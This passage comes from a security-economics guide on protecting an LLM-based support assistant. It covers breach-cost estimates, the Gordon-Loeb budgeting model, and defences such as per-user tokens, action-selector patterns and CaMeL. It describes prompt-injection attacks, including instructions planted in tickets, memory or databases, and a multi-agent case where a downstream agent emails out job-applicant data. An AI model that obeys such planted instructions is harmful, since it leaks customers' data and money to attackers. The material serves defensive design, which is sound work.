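The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each, and no attack succeeded with its strongest safeguards on. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.23%. If the ten attempts in a scenario tended to succeed or fail together, the effective sample would be closer to 129 and the upper limit closer to 2.3%. This is a very good result, but it is too little evidence to call the problem solved. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8, so the model itself accounts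 for much of the improvement.

A large number of tests can also contain very little variety. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One collected 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with attacks they hadn't seen. In the worst case, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and in 11 against the other. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked.

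A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how many different techniques it tested. If 300 tests consist of 30 techniques with ten rewordings each, the highest plausible rate may be closer to 9.5% than to 1%. Even that limit only covers attacks similar to those tested, and an attacker can try others.

### Attacks and ordinary mistakes

An assistant can also pay the wrong refund when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI added a policy on when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so mistakes should be rarer in ordinary work.

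Mistakes are easier to budget for than attacks. Suppose the support assistant handles 100 refund requests a day and wrongly approves 1% of them, with an average refund of 60 euros. These mistakes cost about 22,000 euros a year. The company can estimate this cost by having an employee check a random sample of past refunds, and the cost will stay fairly stable until the model, the instructions or the customers change.

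An attacker asks for the full 200 euros, and when he finds wording that works, he can repeat it until he reaches the daily limit. Losses from attacks may be zero for a year and then 100,000 euros in a day. A sample of ordinary tickets can't reveal this risk, so the company needs separate tests in which somebody tries to cheat the assistant.

### Detection, investigation and recovery

Ordinary mistakes can hide an attack. If the assistant makes one wrong refund a day on average, it will make three or more on about 8% of days by chance. A fraudster who takes one extra refund of 200 euros a day would barely stand out and would collect 73,000 euros in a year. The payment record looks the same in both cases, so an investigator has to read the ticket to tell fraud from a mistake.

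Variability can help the defender too, because an attacker usually has to fail many times first. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack at an early stage. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that gets the attacker blocked. The chance that he succeeds before the first alarm is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 9%

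Without the alarm, an attacker could keep trying until he succeeded. This calculation is optimistic because he can open new accounts, or rent the same model and practise where the company can't see his failures. He would still have to guess the company's instructions and tools, so some failures would probably show up in the company's logs.

After an incident, investigators normally try to reproduce what happened. If a malicious ticket works 0.5% of the time, they have a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 replays, and they need about 600 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. Each replay also has to use the same instructions, retrieved documents, memory notes and model version, and the provider may have withdrawn that version.

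Investigators should therefore rely mainly on records made at the time. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools. For the support assistant, the log should also record which model answered and which version of the instructions it received. These logs contain another copy of the customers' data, so the company needs to restrict access and set a deletion date.

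Variability also makes it hard to prove that a system is clean again. An attacker might have planted a memory note that affects only refunds for one product, and a few hundred normal answers wouldn't rule that out. It's safer to restore the instructions, memory and retrieval store from copies made before the attack, and to replace the access tokens. If the company doesn't know when the attack began, it can't be sure which copies are clean, and it may have to delete the memory and rebuild the retrieval store from checked documents.

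### Why limiting the loss becomes more valuable

Spending on better models and detectors can make a successful attack less likely, but nobody can currently buy a probability of zero. This makes measures that limit the loss more valuable. Suppose the support assistant faces 1,000 independent attempts a year, and the first success leads to three days of fraud at the daily refund limit. The expected annual loss, in euros, would be:

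| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success | Loss with a daily limit of 100,000 | Loss with a daily limit of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 190,000 | 9,500 |
| 0.05% | 39% | 118,000 | 5,900 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 29,000 | 1,400 |

Lowering the payment limit reduces losses more than making the model ten times harder to hijack does. If the payment system enforces the limit, it also works against new kinds of attack, whereas the attack success rate is only an estimate from past tests.

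Prevention matters even less in this example if the number of attempts is very high. With 10,000 attempts, halving the success rate from 0.1% to 0.05% only reduces the chance of at least one success from nearly 100% to 99.3%. If every success instead causes a separate small loss, halving the rate halves the total loss. Prevention therefore helps more against many small frauds than against an attack that needs to succeed only once.

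A more robust model may still be worth buying, especially if it costs no more than the current one. It also helps protect the customer records, which a refund limit can't do, though restricting the assistant to one customer's record per ticket would limit the loss of records too.

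## Estimating the loss and setting the budget

Lowering a refund limit or restricting access to records takes work and makes the service less convenient. To decide whether such measures are worthwhile and how much to spend on prevention, the company has to estimate its losses in euros. The estimate will be rough, but it can still show which risks are worth spending money to reduce.

### From findings to loss scenarios

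A *loss scenario* describes one harmful event specifically enough to put a price on it. "A data breach" is too vague, but "someone with a stolen token copies all 200,000 customer records" is about right. The inventories of data, suppliers and actions supply the scenarios. For each one, the reviewer estimates a yearly probability and a cost, with a range for both. With invented figures, the list for the support assistant might look like this:

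| Scenario | Yearly probability | Cost in euros | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of all customer records | 3% to 20%, middle 10% | 2 to 40 million, middle 10 million | 1,000,000 |
| Refund fraud at the daily limit | 10% to 60%, middle 40% | 100,000 to 500,000, middle 300,000 | 120,000 |
| Ordinary refund mistakes | Certain | 11,000 to 44,000, middle 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Two-day outage | 5% to 30%, middle 10% | 20,000 to 200,000, middle 50,000 | 5,000 |
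| Altered instructions | 1% to 5%, middle 2% | 50,000 to 300,000, middle 100,000 | 2,000 |

The 10% for stolen records is higher than the 3% used earlier for the service account because it covers every route to the records, including suppliers' tokens, before any extra spending on protection. The range for refund fraud is based on the earlier calculation for 1,000 attempts a year.

The middle values add up to an expected annual loss of about 1.15 million euros. The theft of records accounts for 87% of it, so time is better spent improving that estimate than the other four. Using the low value everywhere gives 83,000 euros, and using the high value everywhere gives 8.4 million. The estimates probably aren't all wrong in the same direction, so the true figure should be well inside that range, but the total is too uncertain to present to the nearest thousand.

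The middle cost has to be an average, which can be far above the usual outcome. If nine breaches cost 100,000 euros each and the tenth costs 9.1 million, the average is 1 million, although none of the breaches costs close to that amount.

The reviewer should report the worst case separately. In that case, one attacker steals the records and also runs the refund fraud, costing the company up to 40.5 million euros. The company should compare this figure with its reserves and insurance cover.

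The reviewer can check for missing costs using the four categories in Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026): money the attacker takes, business interruption, response and recovery, and liability to others. Response and recovery appeared in almost 70% of the insurance claims that Verizon broke down this way. Business interruption appeared in only about 10% but made up 22% of the losses, so a company that budgets only for investigators and lawyers could miss a large part of its losses.

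### What breaches cost

The best-known estimate of the average cost of a data breach is $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). It comes from a study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the study relied on interviews and covered 16 countries and 17 industries.

Verizon's study uses about 38,000 American insurance claims with recorded losses, for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025. The median loss was $83,000, about a sixtieth of IBM's average. One claim in ten exceeded $920,000, and one in forty exceeded $5 million.

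Much of the gap comes from comparing an average with a median. Verizon says its average would also be in the millions, but it prefers medians because a few extreme claims distort an average. It withholds the average so that AI tools don't pick it up and it doesn't spread on social media. The two studies also cover different costs. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) names lost business as one reason for this year's increase, while Verizon counts only insurable losses and excludes damage to reputation.

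Verizon calls its figures a floor because insurance policies limit payouts and don't cover some costs. But it also leaves out claims that paid nothing, usually because the loss was smaller than the deductible, the part the customer pays. Tens of thousands of claims had no recorded payout. The $83,000 figure may therefore understate the cost of the incidents in the sample but overstate the cost of a typical incident.

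The median loss rose with company size, from about $38,000 for companies with revenue below $25 million to $96,000 for those between $25 million and $250 million and $283,000 for larger ones. But small companies can lose the largest share of their revenue. The worst 2.5% of their claims exceeded 7% of annual revenue, while the equivalent threshold for larger companies was no more than 2%.

IBM sponsored and analysed its study, and it sells security products. This is a reason for caution about some of the conclusions, though it doesn't make the average wrong. For example, IBM reports that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security had breaches that cost $1.93 million less than those using none. Such organisations may also have larger security teams and better backups, so the difference doesn't measure what the tools saved. Verizon got its data through CyberAcuView,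 an organisation founded by insurers, who benefit if readers buy more cover.

IBM's average breach cost fell by 9% in 2025 and rose by 12% in 2026, according to Infosecurity Europe's *Why data breaches are costing organisations more than ever*. Part of these changes could come from which organisations were sampled, because the sample has about 600 organisations and includes a few very expensive breaches. The average also varies by location. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach in the Benelux Rises* (2026) gives an average of 6.35 million euros in the Benelux.

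Neither study measures the cost of compromising a support assistant. IBM gives an average of $6 million for "AI-enabled" breaches, but these are mainly attacks in which criminals used AI for impersonation or malware, and the victim may not have had an AI system.

A *cost per record* looks like an easy way to adapt these averages, but it misleads when breaches differ greatly in size. Suppose a breach costs 200,000 euros for investigators and lawyers whatever its size, plus 49 euros for each record:

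| Records stolen | Total cost in euros | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 298,000 | 149 |
| 200,000 | 10,000,000 | 50 |

A company that applied the 149 euros per record from small breaches to a breach of 200,000 records would expect to lose almost 30 million euros, about three times too much. If it applied the 50 euros from large breaches to a small one, it would underestimate the loss by two thirds. Losses from very large breaches are harder to estimate, because there are few to learn from and some studies treat them separately. An anonymous summary, databreachcost.pages.dev (2026), says that IBM's 2025 average left out breaches of more than a million records. It's safer to estimate the fixed and variable costs separately, using quotes from a forensics firm and a lawyer.

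### How often breaches happen

Frequency is harder to estimate than cost. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) reports the totals as more than 31,000 incidents and 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. These totals can't be converted into a yearly probability, because nobody knows how many organisations would have appeared in the data if they had suffered a breach. Verizon collects cases from police forces, forensics firms, insurers and others, and describes the collection in its impact study as a sample of convenience.

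The same problem affects IBM's finding that more than 20% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application. Every organisation in the study had already suffered some breach, so the finding doesn't mean that a company with an AI system has a one-in-five chance of losing data this year.

The reports are more useful for checking the mix of scenarios. According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability and 13% with misused credentials, while 48% involved a third party. IBM found that the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). A company that attributes nearly all its risk to prompt injection is probably neglecting ordinary flaws and suppliers.

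A company's own history is weak evidence of how likely rare events are. After five years without a breach, the yearly probability could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Insurers know how many policies they have sold as well as how many claims they have received, so a broker may be able to provide a rate for similar companies. For new kinds of attack, the reviewer has to combine test results with a guess about the number of attempts, and keep the range wide.

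### The Gordon-Loeb model

Once it has a probability and a cost, the company can ask how much prevention is worth buying. The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It uses four quantities:

- *L* is the loss if a breach happens.
- *v* is the probability of a breach without extra spending.
- *z* is the extra amount spent on security.
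- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability of a breach after that spending.

In the original paper, *L* is the loss multiplied by the probability of an attack, and *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds. Strangers can send text to the support assistant every day, so it's reasonable to treat an attack as certain and use the simpler definitions.

The company wants the smallest total of expected loss and spending:

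total cost = *S*(*z*, *v*)*L* + *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra euro reduces the probability of a breach by less than the euro before it, and that no amount of money brings the probability to zero. Spending should therefore rise until the last euro reduces the expected loss by one euro, because each further euro would save less than it costs.

To get a number, the company has to choose a formula for *S*. One of the simplest in the paper is *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how well spending works. The total cost is then

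*vL*/(*az* + 1) + *z*

Its slope, the change in total cost for one more euro of spending, is

1 − *avL*/(*az* + 1)²

The total cost is lowest where the slope is zero. This gives *az* + 1 = √(*avL*), so the best spend is

*z*\* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

If *avL* is 1 or less, even the first euro spent on prevention saves at most a euro, so the best extra spend is zero.

### The support assistant's budget

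This example uses invented inputs and covers only the theft of customer records. At 50 euros a record, the loss *L* from the theft of all 200,000 would be 10 million euros. The probability *v* is 0.1, and *a* is 0.00001 per euro. At that value of *a*, the first 100,000 euros of yearly spending would halve the probability of a breach, and halving it again would take another 200,000.

Then *avL* is 10, its square root is about 3.16, and the best amount to spend is 2.16/0.00001, or about 216,000 euros a year. Spending that much reduces the yearly probability of a breach from 10% to 3.2%. The table compares this result with three variations.

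| Case | Loss from a breach | Best yearly spend | Expected loss that remains | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to 200,000 records | 10,000,000 | 216,000 | 316,000 | 532,000 |
| Same access, twice the cost per record | 20,000,000 | 347,000 | 447,000 | 794,000 |
| Access to 2,000 records | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Access to 200,000 records, 30% of *v* irreducible | 10,000,000 | 165,000 | 565,000 | 729,000 |

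Doubling the loss raises the best amount to spend on prevention by only 61%, because each extra euro achieves less than the last. Restricting access has a much larger effect. If an attacker could reach only 2,000 records, a breach would cost 100,000 euros and further prevention would no longer pay for itself. The total yearly cost would fall from 532,000 euros to 10,000, so the restriction is worth about 522,000 euros a year, before subtracting the cost of building it and of any delay it causes for customers.

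This result holds only if the restriction limits the total number of records an attacker can take. A rule that let an attacker take 2,000 records today and another 2,000 tomorrow would be worth much less. The flat 50 euros a record also understates the cost of a small breach, as the previous example showed. But even at 298,000 euros for 2,000 records, the restriction would be worth about 503,000 euros a year. A best spend of zero means no *extra* prevention for this scenario. The company still needs its ordinary security, and refund fraud remains a separate risk.

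The last row accounts for prompt injection having no complete fix. If spending can't remove 30% of *v*, a 3% yearly chance of a breach always remains, with an expected loss of 300,000 euros. The total cost rises, but the best spend falls to 165,000 euros because spending can reduce less of the risk. The restriction is now worth up to 719,000 euros. When prevention works less well, the company should spend less on it and more on limiting what a breach can reach.

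The claims data offer a check on the 10 million euros. Suppose the company has annual revenue of 100 million euros. For American companies of that size, the worst 2.5% of Verizon's claims began at no more than 2% of revenue, or 2 million euros here. Verizon's figures leave out some costs, but 10 million euros still looks more like the loss from a severe breach than from an average one. With a loss of 2 million euros, the best spend would be about 41,000 euros. The company should therefore agree on the size of the loss before debating the formula.

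### The 37% ceiling and its critics

The model is known for its upper limit on spending. With the formula used here, the best spend never exceeds a quarter of *vL*, the expected loss without extra security. Gordon and Loeb also consider a more general version in which spending can reduce risk faster, and a second family of formulas, *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1). For both, the best spend is always below *vL*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. This limit is about 37% of the expected loss, or 368,000 euros for the support assistant.

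This number is a maximum, and the best amount to spend is often much lower. It is a share of the expected loss of 1 million euros, not of the 10 million that a breach would cost.

In the second family, extremely vulnerable information may not be worth protecting, because a realistic amount of money barely reduces the chance of a breach. With *a* = 0.00001 and a loss of $400,000, extra spending pays only if *v* is between about 10% and 70%. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell one of its businesses. So many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much. The information still matters, so the company has to limit the damage another way, for example by telling fewer people.

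The maximum share of the expected loss worth spending on security depends on how spending reduces the risk. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives an example that meets Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions but in which the best spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition, about the smoothness of the curve relating spending to risk, brings it close to 100%. Spending this much can make sense because a company can remove some threats completely for a fixed price. If removing a threat costs 900,000 euros and saves an expected 1 million, the company should pay.

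However, *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% result to a wide range of formulas. The ceiling therefore holds beyond the two original families of formulas, but not for every formula. Willemson also points out that there is no reason to assume either original family matches a real system, which is probably the more important objection when setting a budget.

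Darapaneni and colleagues apply the ceiling to AI agents. They argue that the budget for human review, automatic shut-offs and activity records shouldn't exceed a third of the expected harm, and that a company spending more is "over-insuring". This limit is too strict. The access restriction in the example would prevent 52% of the expected loss. If it cost 400,000 euros a year, it would exceed their limit and still save the company a net 122,000 euros. The ceiling is based on the assumption that a company buys security in small increments, but a restriction is often a single purchase that removes most of the loss.

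Other researchers have changed the model's assumptions about attackers and time. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. The best spend can then jump from nothing to a very large sum, and may approach the full loss *L*, because enough security makes the attack unprofitable. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) considers several periods and finds that an expected change in technology can lower the best spend. This may apply to AI, since models are getting better at resisting prompt injection and a detector bought on a five-year contract could soon be redundant.

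### Where the estimate can mislead

An expected loss doesn't show how much of the total comes from a few disasters. Out of 100 claims like Verizon's, the cheapest 50 cost at most $4.2 million in total, while the most expensive two or three cost at least $12.5 million. If a company has had only ordinary incidents, an average calculated from its own records will be much too low.

Gordon and Loeb assume a company that cares only about average losses, so they exclude catastrophic ones. Suppose the support company has only 8 million euros in reserves. After spending the recommended 216,000 euros a year, it would still have a 3.2% yearly chance of losing 10 million euros, which would bankrupt it. Over ten years, that chance rises to about 27%, which is probably too high even if the average loss looks acceptable. The company should first work out the largest loss it can survive, then restrict access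 or buy insurance until its worst-case loss is within that limit.

The worst case also depends on which losses can happen together. Verizon found that attacks and serious faults in shared software made up only 2% of claims, but their median cost was about $253,000, and the worst 2.5% exceeded $100 million. Even the largest figures reflect limits on insurance cover. If two scenarios share a supplier or an administrator's password, the reviewer should add their worst cases instead of reporting only the larger one. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original Gordon-Loeb model, which uses fixed inputs, to attacks that arrive in groups.

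A company may also budget too much if it calculates a separate prevention budget for each scenario and adds them up. A better detector might reduce both data theft and refund fraud, so the total could include the same protection twice.

The calculation also counts only the company's own losses. Suppose a breach costs each of the 200,000 customers 20 euros in fraud and wasted time. Including this raises the loss to 14 million euros and the best spend from 216,000 to 274,000 euros. The company has little financial reason to spend the extra 58,000 euros unless customers leave or the law makes it pay, and the same problem arises with suppliers. Only 6.4% of the claims in Verizon's data included liability to others, with a median of around $22,000, but the true share is probably higher because lawsuits often take years. A public body or a regulated company may have to include harm to outsiders,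 and others should at least state it beside their own loss.

The most common objection is that nobody knows *v* or *a*. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find the probabilities, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action of a working agent. These inputs matter because the support assistant's best spend rises from 73,000 euros when *v* is 3% to 347,000 euros when *v* is 20%.

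A moderate error in the prevention budget costs fairly little. If the middle estimates are correct, the lowest total cost is 532,000 euros a year, and spending either 100,000 or 400,000 on prevention raises it to 600,000. The company can therefore spend less than half or nearly double the best amount and lose only 68,000 a year. A rough estimate is enough, as long as it shows whether the right amount is closer to 20,000 or 200,000.

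The case for the restriction depends less on uncertain estimates than the case for any particular prevention budget. The restriction is worth more than 170,000 euros a year even if a full breach costs only 2 million, and calculating its value doesn't require an accurate estimate of how well detectors work.

### Percentages, tiers and what companies report spending

Many companies avoid these estimates and set aside a percentage of the project's cost. IDC's *Agentic AI is critical infrastructure* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which security and governance for AI and agents accounted for an average of 16.7% of planned AI investment worldwide. If the support assistant costs 600,000 euros a year, that share would be about 100,000 euros.

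A fixed percentage is quick to calculate, and managers can compare it across projects without inventing probabilities. But it would set the assistant's security budget at 100,000 euros whether the assistant could reach 200,000 records or 2,000. IDC itself says that failures become more severe as an agent's capabilities and permissions increase, which is a good argument against a fixed percentage. The survey also covers planned spending, includes governance as well as security, and doesn't show whether companies that spend 16.7% suffer smaller losses than others.

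In IBM's main study, 64% of organisations planned to spend more on security after a breach. In a follow-up in May 2026, 85% planned to do so after learning about the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models. The follow-up reached 456 of the original 602 organisations, and 356 of those knew about the models. These answers suggest that budgets are likely to grow, but the organisations had all suffered breaches, and an intention to spend more doesn't show whether the previous amount was too low.

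Budgeting by tiers is a better shortcut for a company with dozens of AI systems. The company might put a tool that answers questions from public documents in the lowest tier, one that reads personal data in the middle, and one that can also pay out money or delete files at the top. Each tier has its own minimum protection and budget. A restriction can move a system down a tier, so project managers have a reason to ask for less access. However, two systems in the same tier may differ a great deal, and staff may understate a system's powers to avoid the more expensive tier.

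With the values of *v* and *a* used here, extra prevention pays only when a breach would cost more than 1 million euros. The company could combine the methods by using that figure as the lower boundary of its top tier, calculating a separate budget for the few systems above it, and giving the rest a standard amount. The support assistant would start above the boundary, but would drop well below it if the company limited an attacker's reach to 2,000 records and also lowered the refund limit.

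## Choosing controls and deciding their order

A company can rarely put every security control in place at once, and some controls make others unnecessary. The choice is easier if the company first works out which part of the expected loss each control would change.

### What each control changes

| What changes | Controls | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data an attacker can reach | Deleting old logs, per-user permissions | Developers' time, no access to old cases |
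| Actions he can trigger | Removing tools, spending limits, human approval | Staff time, delays on busy days |
| Probability of compromise | Patches, short-lived tokens, separating agents, detectors | Lost functions, blocked customers |
| Time to detection | Logs, alerts on refunds and failed tool calls | False alarms, another copy of the data |
| Cost of recovery | Revocation, backups, delayed payments | Practice runs, slower service |

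Sorting controls this way shows gaps. A company that has bought three prompt-injection detectors has tried to make one kind of attack less likely to succeed, but a successful attack would still do as much damage as before.

Removing data and permissions should usually come first. An attacker can't steal a deleted ticket or use a revoked token, however he gets in, whereas a detector does nothing against someone who holds the service account's key. Removal also takes little work to maintain.

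The order matters because controls overlap. Refund fraud has an expected cost of 120,000 euros a year. Lowering the daily limit from 100,000 to 5,000 euros saves 114,000 of that. If separating the assistant into two parts made fraud 90% less likely, it would save 108,000 euros on its own, but only 5,400 once the lower limit was in place. The limit would likewise save much less if the separation came first. The company should therefore start with the limit, because it is cheaper and more certain to work.

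Sometimes another order is right. If an attacker is already inside, the company should revoke tokens and preserve the logs before deleting anything, because investigators will need the evidence. An endpoint that anyone can use without a login needs fixing the same day. If nobody knows which permissions the assistant uses, the company can log their use for a few weeks to learn which ones are safe to remove. If an agent can delete files, the company should first make a backup that the agent can't reach. Some systems, such as one that looks for fraud across all customers, need all their data to work, so monitoring and recovery matter more for them.

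### Removing data and permissions

The support assistant's log holds 730,000 conversations. Keeping only the last 90 days would leave 90,000 and cut the expected number of passwords in the log from 73 to 9. But employees could no longer look up last year's complaints, and investigators would lose evidence. At Salesloft, for example, a 90-day log would not have covered the start of the attack, five months before the thefts. A reasonable compromise is to delete the conversation text after 90 days and keep a short record of each action (time, ticket number, tool and amount) for two years. The company can move any tickets it must legally keep longer to an archive that the assistant can't search.

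*Per-user permissions* replace the service account's access to everything. A customer logs in before she writes, and the ticketing system issues a token that identifies her, lists what the assistant may do for her and expires after ten minutes. The database checks the token on every request and returns only her records. Software fills in the customer number, because if the model could choose it, a malicious ticket could cause the model to enter another customer's. When an employee uses the assistant, the token carries that employee's rights.

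*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent have at most the access rights of the person using it, and fewer where possible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend credentials that expire when the job is done.

Per-user tokens take developers' time and have other drawbacks. The assistant can no longer tell whether other customers are reporting the same fault, unless developers build a tool that returns only totals. A customer who has lost her login has to wait for an employee. The service that issues the tokens also becomes a target, because whoever controls it can issue a token for any customer. The theft at Cloudflare showed that a token's narrow scope matters more than its short lifetime.

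### Dropping the model's privileges

Per-user tokens are one way to apply David C's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Because that person may be in control of the model, the rule allows the model to do only what they could do anyway. It therefore doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

An email that merely claims to come from a customer gets only a stranger's privileges, because anyone can forge a sender's address. The assistant may answer it from the public help articles but shouldn't open an account. The lower privileges have to last as long as the email's text stays in the model's context or memory. Otherwise an attacker could plant an instruction in one ticket and wait for the assistant to regain its higher privileges.

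The rule becomes awkward when one conversation contains text from several people. Suppose a customer pastes in an email from a courier. The courier has no right to see her orders, so strictly speaking the assistant shouldn't look them up while it can read his email. One solution is to have a second model, without tools, extract the tracking number and pass only that to the assistant.

Refunds need an extra step, because a customer may request one but not approve it. Under the rule, the assistant may file the request, but ordinary software or an employee has to decide. The payment system can decide simple cases by checking that the order exists, the customer has returned the goods and nobody has already refunded them. It should pay refunds only to the card used for the purchase.

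A daily limit reduces the damage from anything these checks miss. Suppose the assistant normally pays 60 refunds a day averaging 60 euros, or 3,600 euros a day. A limit of 5,000 euros is enough for an ordinary day, but if refunds double after Christmas, about 37 customers a day will have to wait for an employee. A fraudster could also use up the limit and delay everyone else's refunds. A separate limit for each customer makes this harder.

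### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that come close to meeting it, though each makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
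| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its sequence of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a yes, a no or a number | Falsify the answer about his own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text and returns values that the planner can't see | Falsify a value |
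| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program that calls the tools and the reading model | Falsify a value |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier steps, such as a search |

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. The support assistant's model would turn each ticket into a form with a request type from a fixed list, an order number and a reason code. Ordinary software would check the form and act on it. The model could then write a reply from the result, without seeing the ticket again.

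An attacker could still file a false refund request, but he couldn't have the customer list emailed to himself, because no form does that. The drawback is that the forms don't cover unusual requests, so a customer who wants half her order sent to her sister would have to wait for an employee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for these trade-offs through ten case studies but don't measure them.

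### How CaMeL works

*CaMeL* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) implements code-then-execute. It suits assistants whose tasks vary too much for a fixed form. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to make a return label with the new address in a customer's ticket and email the label to the customer.

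1. A *privileged* model reads the employee's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program that opens the ticket, extracts the address, creates a label and emails it to the customer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the address, a *quarantined* model without tools reads the ticket and returns the address. The privileged model never sees it.
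4. The interpreter attaches *capabilities* to each value, which are labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the labels. For example, it might refuse to email a customer's details to anyone except that customer.

If the ticket contains a hidden request for every customer's address, nothing happens, because the program has no step that would carry it out. The attacker can still supply a false address, which only a policy could catch.

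CaMeL's design treats whoever makes the request as trusted, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this among the gaps that companies need to fill. This gap is serious for the support assistant because most of its requests come from customers. The company would have to treat every ticket as data and give the planner a standing instruction instead. Since that instruction would be the same for every ticket, developers might as well write the program once themselves.

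### What CaMeL and its successors achieve

CaMeL has done very well against attacks but can prevent an agent from completing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public set of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison, so CaMeL might do better in a system built around it.

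The policies that guard against false values seem to reduce performance especially sharply. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halves CaMeL's performance on the banking tasks. CaMeL's labels can also miss a leak. If a program skips a step because a customer's balance is high, the variable that the step would have changed stays the same. That variable now reveals something about the balance, but CaMeL doesn't label it as secret. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs that its labels follow the data. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and the attacker succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs under attack.

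The loss of function is smaller with more capable models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because CaMeL fixes its program before reading any data, so it can't add a step when the data contain something unexpected.

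Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a weakness that matters to companies that divide an assistant into several agents. In their demonstration, which uses three agents all running CaMeL, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants. A second agent fetches the applicants' details from a database in which the researchers have planted an instruction to email everything to an outside address. The coordinator doesn't follow the instruction, but it copies the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as trusted, so it follows the planted instruction and emails the data out.

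Their solution, *multi-CaMeL*, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents per task:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. A company with a current model would see a smaller security gain, because two older models account for nearly all of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Like other fixed tests, this one doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker who adapts, which is the main reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model.

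CaMeL is harder to use with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), such agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models when using CaMeL. Attackers could also steer an agent between steps already in its program. For example, if the program includes a step for dismissing a cookie notice, an advertisement can imitate that notice.

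CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. It works out every path the program could take and tests each against a rule, such as requiring an eligibility check before any refund. If a path breaks the rule, the planner receives that path and tries again. The check sometimes blocks a safe program, but it catches an unsafe one before the agent is partway through the task.

The support company probably doesn't need CaMeL for routine tickets, because a fixed form covers them. CaMeL fits employees' requests better, because they vary and come from people the company trusts.

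### Human approval

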